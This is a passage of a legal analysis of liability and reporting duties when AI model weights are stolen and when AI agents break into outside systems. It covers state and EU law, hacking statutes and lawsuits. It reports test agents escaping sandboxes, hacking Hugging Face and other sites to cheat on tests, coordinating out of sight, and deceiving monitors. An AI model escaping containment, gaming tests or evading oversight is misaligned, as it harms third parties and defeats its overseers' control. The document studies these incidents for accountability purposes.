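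On the day of the theft, the developer does not have to report it, because nobody has been injured and the agent has attacked no one. This is true even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because a contractor took them and the model did nothing. An emergency rule requires the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that has injured nobody is not yet a critical safety incident, so the rule doesn't apply, however dangerous the model is.

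On the day of the hospital's loss, the developer's duty to report depends on whether any patient is injured. The agent's attack is the kind of unsupervised cyberattack the definition lists, but $40 million is far below the threshold. To reach it, the gang would have to do the same damage to 26 hospitals, and a court would have to treat all the attacks as a single incident. But if one patient is injured because the computers are down, the developer probably has to report, since any bodily injury that results from stolen weights is enough. The laws do not define "results in", so the developer could argue that the injury resulted from the gang's crime and not from the theft.

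California then gives the developer 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer may not learn for months that the gang used its model, and no deadline starts until it does.

If a model copied its own weights out of the company, the developer might have to report it even if no one was hurt. This duty would apply if the model deceived the developer's monitoring to do so, outside a test, and this showed an increased risk of catastrophe. It seems odd to treat the loss so differently depending on whether a person or the model took the files, since a gang can do as much damage with either copy.

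Under these thresholds, SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify. That summary gives the thresholds as 50 casualties or $1 billion, but omits that one injury is enough when somebody has taken the weights.

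SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which would cover the hospital's loss. Under that definition, stolen weights count if they lead to "damage to, or loss of, property" of any value. But the definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and creates no duty to report. The law would not protect the contractor, because it covers employees who take their concerns to officials or to responsible people inside the company, not someone who posts the weights online.

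Even when a report is due, the hospital may never see it. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries without names. In a lawsuit, the hospital could ask a judge to order the developer to produce its copy of the report.

### Earlier drafts covered theft itself

Legislators in California and New York at first wanted developers to report stolen weights even if no one was hurt. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place, including against sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would have had to report the theft, accidental release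 or escape of weights within 72 hours if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required yearly audits and the ability to shut the model down.

SB 1047 would very likely have required the developer in the example case to report the theft within three days, since the stolen model had serious hacking abilities. The shutdown rule would not have helped, because it covered only copies the developer controlled. Newsom objected in his veto message, quoted by KQED, that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

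SB 53, the replacement, originally had a broader reporting duty. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the clause on weights. New York made a similar change. The National Law Review lists "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights" among the safety incidents in the RAISE Act before its 2026 amendment. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that this earlier version also had much larger penalties, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

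The case for the narrower duty is weak when a developer confirms that a complete model has been stolen. While only a few copies exist, police may be able to seize them and hosting sites may be able to delete them, but a report that arrives after an injury is too late for that. The case is stronger for lesser incidents, since a state agency can do little with a report of every suspicious login. Limiting reports also has a security benefit, because a file describing how thieves got into a leading AI company would itself be a target for thieves.

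### The European duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, including in California.

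"Adequate" is vague, but Recital 115, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, makes clear that weights are included. The recital lists accidental leakage and model theft among the dangers to consider, and securing weights among the ways to respond.

Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up with the Commission's backing. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, which tests AI models. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

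Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to keep out. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that these must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code lists measures for unreleased weights, such as a register of every place they are stored, encryption, and alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. It also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights, and for barriers that stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter as a whole goes far beyond what companies were doing.

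A background check would have been unlikely to catch the contractor if he had no criminal record, but the copying alert was designed to detect thefts like his. If the developer had signed the code but installed no such alert, the Commission would ask the developer what it had used instead.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exception is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but it means a developer's duty to guard a model can lapse when a rival releases the weights of a more capable one.

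### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". A theft that has harmed no one does not obviously fit this definition. The code fills this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, among them "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both theft by a person and a model copying itself.

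A signatory has five days from learning of such a breach to send its first report, so the contractor's theft would be reportable long before the gang attacked anyone. After the attack, a second deadline would run from when the developer learned that its model was involved. The developer would have two days to report if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if a patient died, and 15 for other serious harm to people or property. A hospital can be critical infrastructure, though the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible because the hospital's technicians later restored the computers. The $40 million loss might still count as serious harm to property.

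According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), reports must cover the chain of events, the people affected, the model's part in the incident and the root cause, and developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The AI Act keeps these reports confidential. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier for a company's lawyers to agree to one.

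These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, inspect models and have them withdrawn from the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A fine that size could change a developer's security budget, but California's $1 million fine would not.

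| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Is theft alone reportable? | Yes, under the code | No | No | No |
| Time to report | 2 to 15 days (5 for theft) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
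| Yearly outside audit by law | No | No | No | From 2028 |

### Does the AI Act cover an unreleased model?

The Act's duties may not apply in the example case, because the developer had not released the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another provision exempts research, testing and development before release from the whole Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If that is right, the developer had no duty under the Act to guard this model or report its theft, even if it sold other models in Europe.

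The opposing argument is that other parts of the Act would be strange if it covered a model only from the day it went on sale. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, which can happen months before release. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use, and Recital 115 calls for cybersecurity throughout the model's life, where appropriate.

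Internal use weakens a developer's argument that it has not placed a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that the boundary between a model and a system is uncertain, and that adding a user interface can be enough to turn a model into a system. Employees who use a new model before its release usually do so through such an interface.

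The developer's best reply is that much of this comes from recitals and guidance. The binding text exempts research, and the EU's highest court has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override binding text. No EU court appears to have ruled on how the exemption applies to models like this one.

Whether the exemption applies probably depends on what the developer was doing with the model. If it had only trained and tested the model in California, the exemption is likely to hold. If its staff in Dublin were using the model, as in the earlier example, and their code went into products sold in Europe, the Commission would have a good case that research had ended. The distinction makes little sense for security, because a stolen unreleased model can be more dangerous than anything the company sells.

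### How a broken statute helps in a private suit

New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private suits under their laws, and in California only the attorney general can collect the penalty. The AI Act gives victims no claim for damages either. But all three state laws leave existing remedies in place, so the hospital can still sue for negligence and use a breach of the statute as proof of carelessness.

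In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the claimant proves that the defendant violated a statute, that the violation injured a person or property, that the statute was designed to prevent that kind of injury, and that the victim belonged to the group it was designed to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

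Suppose the developer's framework promised that nobody could copy weights without a second person's approval, and managers had dropped the rule to meet a deadline. That would breach SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The hospital could also plausibly show that a second person would have stopped the contractor.

Whether the law was meant to prevent this kind of injury is a harder question. The developer would argue that the legislature was concerned with catastrophes, and that $40 million is 4% of the lowest sum it had in mind. The hospital could reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the careless storage of models and unsupervised cyberattacks, and that one injured patient is enough to make a theft reportable. The developer probably has the better argument if the loss is purely financial, and the hospital if patients were hurt.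 The hospital would also have to persuade the judge that a developer owes strangers a duty of care, because California courts have generally used the presumption to prove a breach of duty, not to create the duty.

If the presumption fails, the jury can still hear about the framework. A company that wrote down a precaution and then abandoned it will find it hard to argue that no reasonable company would have taken it. Unfortunately, this gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep the framework vague.

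A failure to report would help the hospital's claim less, because the hospital would have to show that a timely report would have led someone to stop the attack. In the example case, no state law required a report until after the attack. In Europe, an injured patient could argue that a breach of the AI Act's security rules triggers the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect.

### What shareholders learn

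A developer listed on an American stock exchange may have to tell investors about a theft of weights before it has to tell California. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of an unreleased model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train could easily qualify, even if no one was injured. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

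Listed companies must also describe their material risks in advance. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these descriptions match what later goes wrong. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. In half of the 1,901 incidents for which they had filings from before and after, the company did not disclose that type of risk in either filing.

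Filings covered 67% of failures of the company's own systems, a group that includes security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose risks to themselves and leave out harm to others. Stolen weights are a direct loss to the company, so it would probably warn of theft in its filings but say little about harm to hospitals.

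Such warnings can be very general. Nearly half of the valid matches in the study relied on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and only 1% of incidents led a company to add details of the incident to its text. The study covered harm from AI systems in use, not thefts of weights, so it is only indirect evidence of how a company would report a theft.

Shareholders who lost money because of a misleading filing could sue the developer, but the hospital could not because it bought no shares. It could still show a jury the filing and the developer's other public warnings as evidence that the theft was foreseeable.

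## Who answers when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody had stolen the models, and each company was running its own, so once it admitted the break-in, the victims knew whom to blame and that it could pay. But no court appears to have decided yet whether any of the companies is liable. The main American hacking statute punishes people who mean to break in, and the companies describe the break-ins as accidents.

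The example case has the opposite problem. The gang in State B wanted to break into computers, so it fits the hacking statute well, but the hospital may never learn who its members are. The hospital can easily find the developer, which did not run the agent or want to hack anyone.

### What the agents did

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, while about 700 carried out the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it found out days later, when Hugging Face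 told it.

*MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) reports a similar incident earlier, in May, when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers had discovered it.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The company said in a September assessment that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when one of its models hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure.

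In earlier attacks, criminals told an AI to break into computers and gave it some direction along the way, while the Hugging Face attack apparently happened without human instruction or direction, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). That makes the companies hard to prosecute. But a negligence claim against them is stronger than one against the developer in the example case, because no thief or gang came between their tests and the harm.

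### Hacking that no human intended

The contractor in the example case might escape a hacking charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because he had permission to open the folder. OpenAI's agents plainly had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers, but intent would be harder to prove. The Act's best-known offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had intended this.

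The Act also contains three offences of damaging a computer. The most serious requires the defendant to knowingly send a program or command and intend the damage. The other two require the defendant to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage. One of these also requires recklessness about the damage, while the other requires no proof of fault about it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that the recklessness offence could apply to a company that disables a capable model's safeguards and runs it in an environment connected to outside networks.

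The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* objects that even the offences aimed at carelessness require intentional access. The statute's wording supports this objection, because "recklessly" applies to causing damage, not to gaining access. A prosecutor relying on Ballard Spahr's theory would still have to prove that someone meant the agents to enter a computer without permission. A company's carelessness about where its agents could go would not obviously be enough.

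The software's choice of target matters less. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not picked them, and he said he had not meant to damage any. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute then required him to intend only the unauthorised access. By that reasoning, the gang is guilty even though its agent picked the hospital, because it sent the agent to break into other people's computers. OpenAI can distinguish its case from Morris's because it wanted its agents to attack only the targets in its test.

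A prosecutor could try to attribute the agents' intent to OpenAI. Companies normally commit crimes through employees acting in the course of their jobs, and the agents were trying to get into Hugging Face. According to the blog post, the legal news site Above the Law took roughly this approach, which the post rejects as a way of granting personhood to software. American agency law supports that objection. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent in the legal sense. A court would therefore look for intent among the people at OpenAI. The theory would be even weaker against Anthropic, because the company had told its models that the targets were simulated.

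Prosecutors have a better argument that a company intended a break-in if its agents have broken into computers before. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the state's complaint. Courts sometimes infer that a defendant intended a result he knew was practically certain. A company that kept running the same test after dozens of break-ins would be closer to having that knowledge than one whose agent escaped for the first time. It could still reply that it had changed its safeguards after each incident and expected them to work.

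These rules protect developers even more when somebody else runs the model. An essay in Just Security explains that a person who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they intended to further it, which is hard to show for a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. In the example case, the developer did not supply the tool willingly. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as the gang did in this case.

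### The victim's own claim under the hacking statute

The Act also lets victims sue, but only "the violator". A victim therefore has to prove one of the offences, including the required intention, though only on the balance of probabilities. The victim must also show a listed kind of harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or interference with medical care.

The hospital could meet these conditions in a suit against the gang. The Act defines loss to include the cost of restoring systems and revenue lost because a service was interrupted, which covers much of the $40 million. The Act can also apply to computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications.

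Suing a developer under the Act is much harder. Its civil clause bars any claim for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added these words in 2001, two years after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion in a suit that relied on the Act and concerned faulty floppy-disk controllers in laptops. That wording fits a claim that a developer trained a model badly or gave it weak safeguards.

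Hugging Face could try to avoid the Act's bar on careless-design claims by complaining about how OpenAI ran its test rather than how it designed the model, and the hospital could likewise argue that its complaint is about careless storage. But neither argument would establish the missing intention. California's computer-crime statute does not help either, because it generally requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". Both victims would do better with ordinary negligence claims, which the bar does not cover because they are not brought under the Act.

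### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that month that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier". He said the bureau should pursue people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", Tucker reports. That standard would exclude all four companies, unless investigators found something very different from what the companies have described.

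Patel also said that the government could not punish people "if they created something lawfully and then a criminal took it". This is close to the developer's position in the example case. His remarks do not bind prosecutors, but they suggest that the FBI would treat the developer as a victim and look for the contractor and the gang. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying that the Justice Department did not plan to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law.

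Former prosecutors disagree about how far the department could go. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. He thought it would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, a description that fits the gang better than OpenAI. Ballard Spahr still thinks the order increases the risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards.

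### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, avoided the problem of intent by bringing a civil suit under other laws. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The BBC, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), said this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the Hugging Face attack.

The complaint alleges a pattern beyond a single attack, in which OpenAI's agents took data from Australian government websites, gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, and in some cases reached other organisations' employee records. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and says it mostly sent public information and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo,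 2026) reports that he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

One of his two claims is public nuisance, which in California means a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI endangered critical infrastructure, institutions and the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Lawyers have extended this old doctrine to products before. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous.

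OpenAI could answer that a break-in ends, while lead paint stays on a wall and keeps poisoning children. The state's best reply is that the nuisance is the testing, which continues. The 80 incidents support that reply, but Bonta would still have to show that each test put a considerable number of people at risk.

According to Stanciuc, Bonta's complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about how it tests its models. Bonta has to prove only that the statements were likely to deceive people, not that anyone at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which Bonta contrasts the company's promises with models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors.

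The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky conduct, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counts once, or $2.5 billion if OpenAI misled a million people and each person counts as a violation.

OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. The other labs' disclosures support OpenAI's claim that they have the same problem, but they may not help in court. Any lab will find it harder to call the next escape unforeseeable if every major lab knew that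 test agents could get out.

Neither the nuisance claim nor the deception claim easily fits stolen weights. The developer in the example case did not promote its model as the paint companies promoted lead paint, and a court can't order it to remove the danger once copies have spread. A nuisance order would be more useful before a theft, to make a careless developer guard its weights. The deception claim depends on what the developer said. If it promised the public that only a handful of vetted employees could reach its weights, when a contractor could also copy them, the state would have a respectable case.

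The hospital would not receive any of the penalties. It could bring its own nuisance claim, because California lets a private party sue over a public nuisance that causes it special injury, and the loss of its computers would probably qualify. But it would have to prove that the developer's conduct was a substantial cause of the attack, so the argument about the intervening crimes would arise again.

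### The other suits and inquiries

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September. Private claimants have to show a loss of their own. People whose employee records the agents reached could struggle to show this in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone is not enough for a damages claim.

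Hugging Face would have a stronger claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). He also said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. Hugging Face's decision leaves the legal questions to regulators and other claimants.

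Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI in early August that it "may have violated State and federal law", as quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Such a letter has no legal force, but a company that destroyed records after receiving one would face serious legal trouble. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had joined the letter, announced an investigation and a subpoena to OpenAI.

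The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the inquiry in the filing for its stock market listing. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

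The FTC's powers fit a theft of weights better than the hacking statute does. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the agency proceed against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had allegedly allowed hackers to steal the payment details of hundreds of thousands of guests. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat customers unfairly when it is itself a victim of the crime. The FTC could argue by analogy that a developer behaves unfairly if its poor security lets criminals obtain a powerful hacking model.

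The analogy is imperfect because Wyndham's guests had trusted it with their data, while the hospital and its patients had no dealings with the developer. The FTC would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, which would be easier for harm to patients than for a hospital's lost revenue. Its main remedy would be an order to improve security. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had most often used to recover money in court for victims.

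The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers think the EU AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests, just as it may cover the unreleased model in the example case. If the Commission opens a case, its decision could therefore affect how the Act treats stolen weights, even though nobody stole any from these companies.

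### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic described claims over autonomous agents as a significant and unpredictable risk, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The warning concerns agents that cause harm while acting for users. Anthropic said it was uncertain who is responsible for an agent's actions and whether its contracts would protect the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) likewise describes a potentially vast and unknown risk if the technology goes rogue.

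Prospectuses list almost every conceivable danger because a company that omits one may later have to compensate shareholders. The remark about contracts is more informative. A developer can require a business customer to cover claims arising from the customer's use of an agent. This may spare the developer the final cost, but an outsider can still sue the developer. If thieves run the model, there is no customer to cover the claims.

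### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for the agents' hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's terms. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

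The standard for developers would remove the obstacle that now protects OpenAI. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, so it could not deny knowing about them, and the dispute would be about whether its precautions were reasonable. This is essentially a negligence standard with prison as a possible penalty, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan, before he introduced the bill, as liability for "reckless design", which would be harder to prove than negligence, especially against a company that made an honest mistake.

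On 葉's account, the developer in the example case could be liable under the bill, because a developer's liability does not seem to depend on running the agent. The developer knew that its model could hack. The hospital would argue that reasonable precautions against hacking include keeping such a model away from criminals. The developer would answer that the bill is about safeguards in an agent, that its own safeguards worked until the gang removed them, and that the gang turned the model into an agent. A court could accept either reading. If Congress wants the bill to cover stolen models, it should say explicitly that precautions include securing the weights.

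The part of the bill that covers operators would add little against the gang, which already commits an offence under the existing statute. It would matter more for an ordinary business that bought an agent, ignored signs that it was breaking into computers, and kept using it.

### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes what appears to be the same bill, a House Democrat's draft from the same month, as a way for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers. The hospital is a third party because it never bought anything from the developer or agreed to its terms.

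Making it easier to sue would not necessarily win the hospital's case, though. The hospital can already sue for negligence. The developer's strongest defences are that it owed strangers no duty and that two sets of criminals caused the harm. If an act helped victims obtain evidence, for example, the developer could still use both defences. To cover stolen weights reliably, the act would need a rule on intervening crime, such as one that makes a developer liable when its poor security allowed the theft.

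The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability rule closely fits the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend it and Hugging Face was a third party. The victim would also not have to argue about what any employee intended.

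Whether that rule would cover the example case depends on whose intention counts. The hospital would call the attack unintended because the developer did not intend it. But the gang intended to break into organisations for money and the agent obeyed, so the developer would argue that the rule concerns only models that misbehave. The hospital could reply that no one told the agent to pick a hospital, but this is only a partial answer because the gang had left the choice of target to the agent. The developer seems to have the better reading unless the final text mentions theft. Evaluators inside the company might help the hospital more, if they noticed how easily a contractor could copy the weights.

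Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that Congress should adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reports. He also thought that companies could already be held accountable under existing tort law and the FTC's powers. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, but it would still have to connect the developer to a crime that strangers committed with a stolen copy of the model.

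None of these proposals is law, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Donald Trump has resisted heavier regulation and could veto them. In September he preferred safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House, which he called "morally binding". But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has told lawmakers that he opposes exempting AI labs from liability, so the administration does not seem to want to shield them from all lawsuits.

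### When nobody knows who runs the agent

All these suits and inquiries depend on knowing who ran the agents. OpenAI could confirm that the agents at Hugging Face were its own because it had run them. When customers use a model on its developer's servers, the developer has their account details, payment records and request history. The developer has no such records when a gang runs its own copy of the model.

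American courts let victims sue unnamed defendants and then demand records that might identify them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people who had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services. Within about two months it had named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had an advantage the hospital lacks, because the defendants had used Microsoft's own servers.

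The hospital would have to start with the company in State C that rented out the servers. That company may know how the gang paid and where it logged in from, though the gang may have used stolen cards or cryptocurrency. The company could be outside the reach of an American subpoena, in which case the hospital would need help from State C's courts or police. If the company keeps renting to the gang after the hospital warns it, the hospital might have a claim against the company under State C's law. It would be much harder to hold the company responsible if it rented out the servers without suspecting anything.

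Two further proposals in Congress would make agents easier to trace. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write standards for identifying agents. Gottheimer wants companies to "know exactly who's behind" the agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

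Criminals would not register a stolen model under their own names, but such rules could still help indirectly. If most lawful agents carried identification, the hospital's security software could block agents without it, much as mail systems filter messages from senders they can't verify. However, an agent that breaks in by imitating a member of staff would not present itself as an agent, so this check could miss it.

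O'Keefe (2025) proposes in the Fordham Law Review to impose legal duties directly on AI systems, since leading models can already read laws and reason about them. An agent trained to obey computer-crime law might refuse to break into the hospital even without supervision. Such training could have prevented the intrusions during tests if it had worked and the model had recognised that its targets were real. It would do less to stop the gang, which could remove that training along with the other safeguards. The hospital also could not get compensation from the agent, because software has no money of its own.

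If investigators do trace the gang to State B, the hospital will need that state's police to make arrests and its courts to seize money. State B may be unwilling to help, and may even have hired the gang.

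## When does an AI system's cyber operation count as the act of a state?

If State B hired the gang, State D can bring a complaint against State B instead of asking it for help. Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, State D would have to show that the attack on the hospital is attributable to State B and breached one of State B's international obligations.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as customary law. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints them with the commission's commentary and records 154 references to them by courts, tribunals and similar bodies up to January 2010.

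The articles do not mention software. Milanovic (2020) describes the state as an abstract entity that can act only through human beings, and the commission's commentary also requires an act or omission by a person or group. State D must therefore identify people whose conduct counts as State B's and connect the agent to them. It usually doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to harm the hospital, because intent matters only if the obligation requires it. OpenAI's best defence under the American hacking statute, that nobody intended the break-in, would therefore often not help a state.

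### Soldiers, officials and authorised companies

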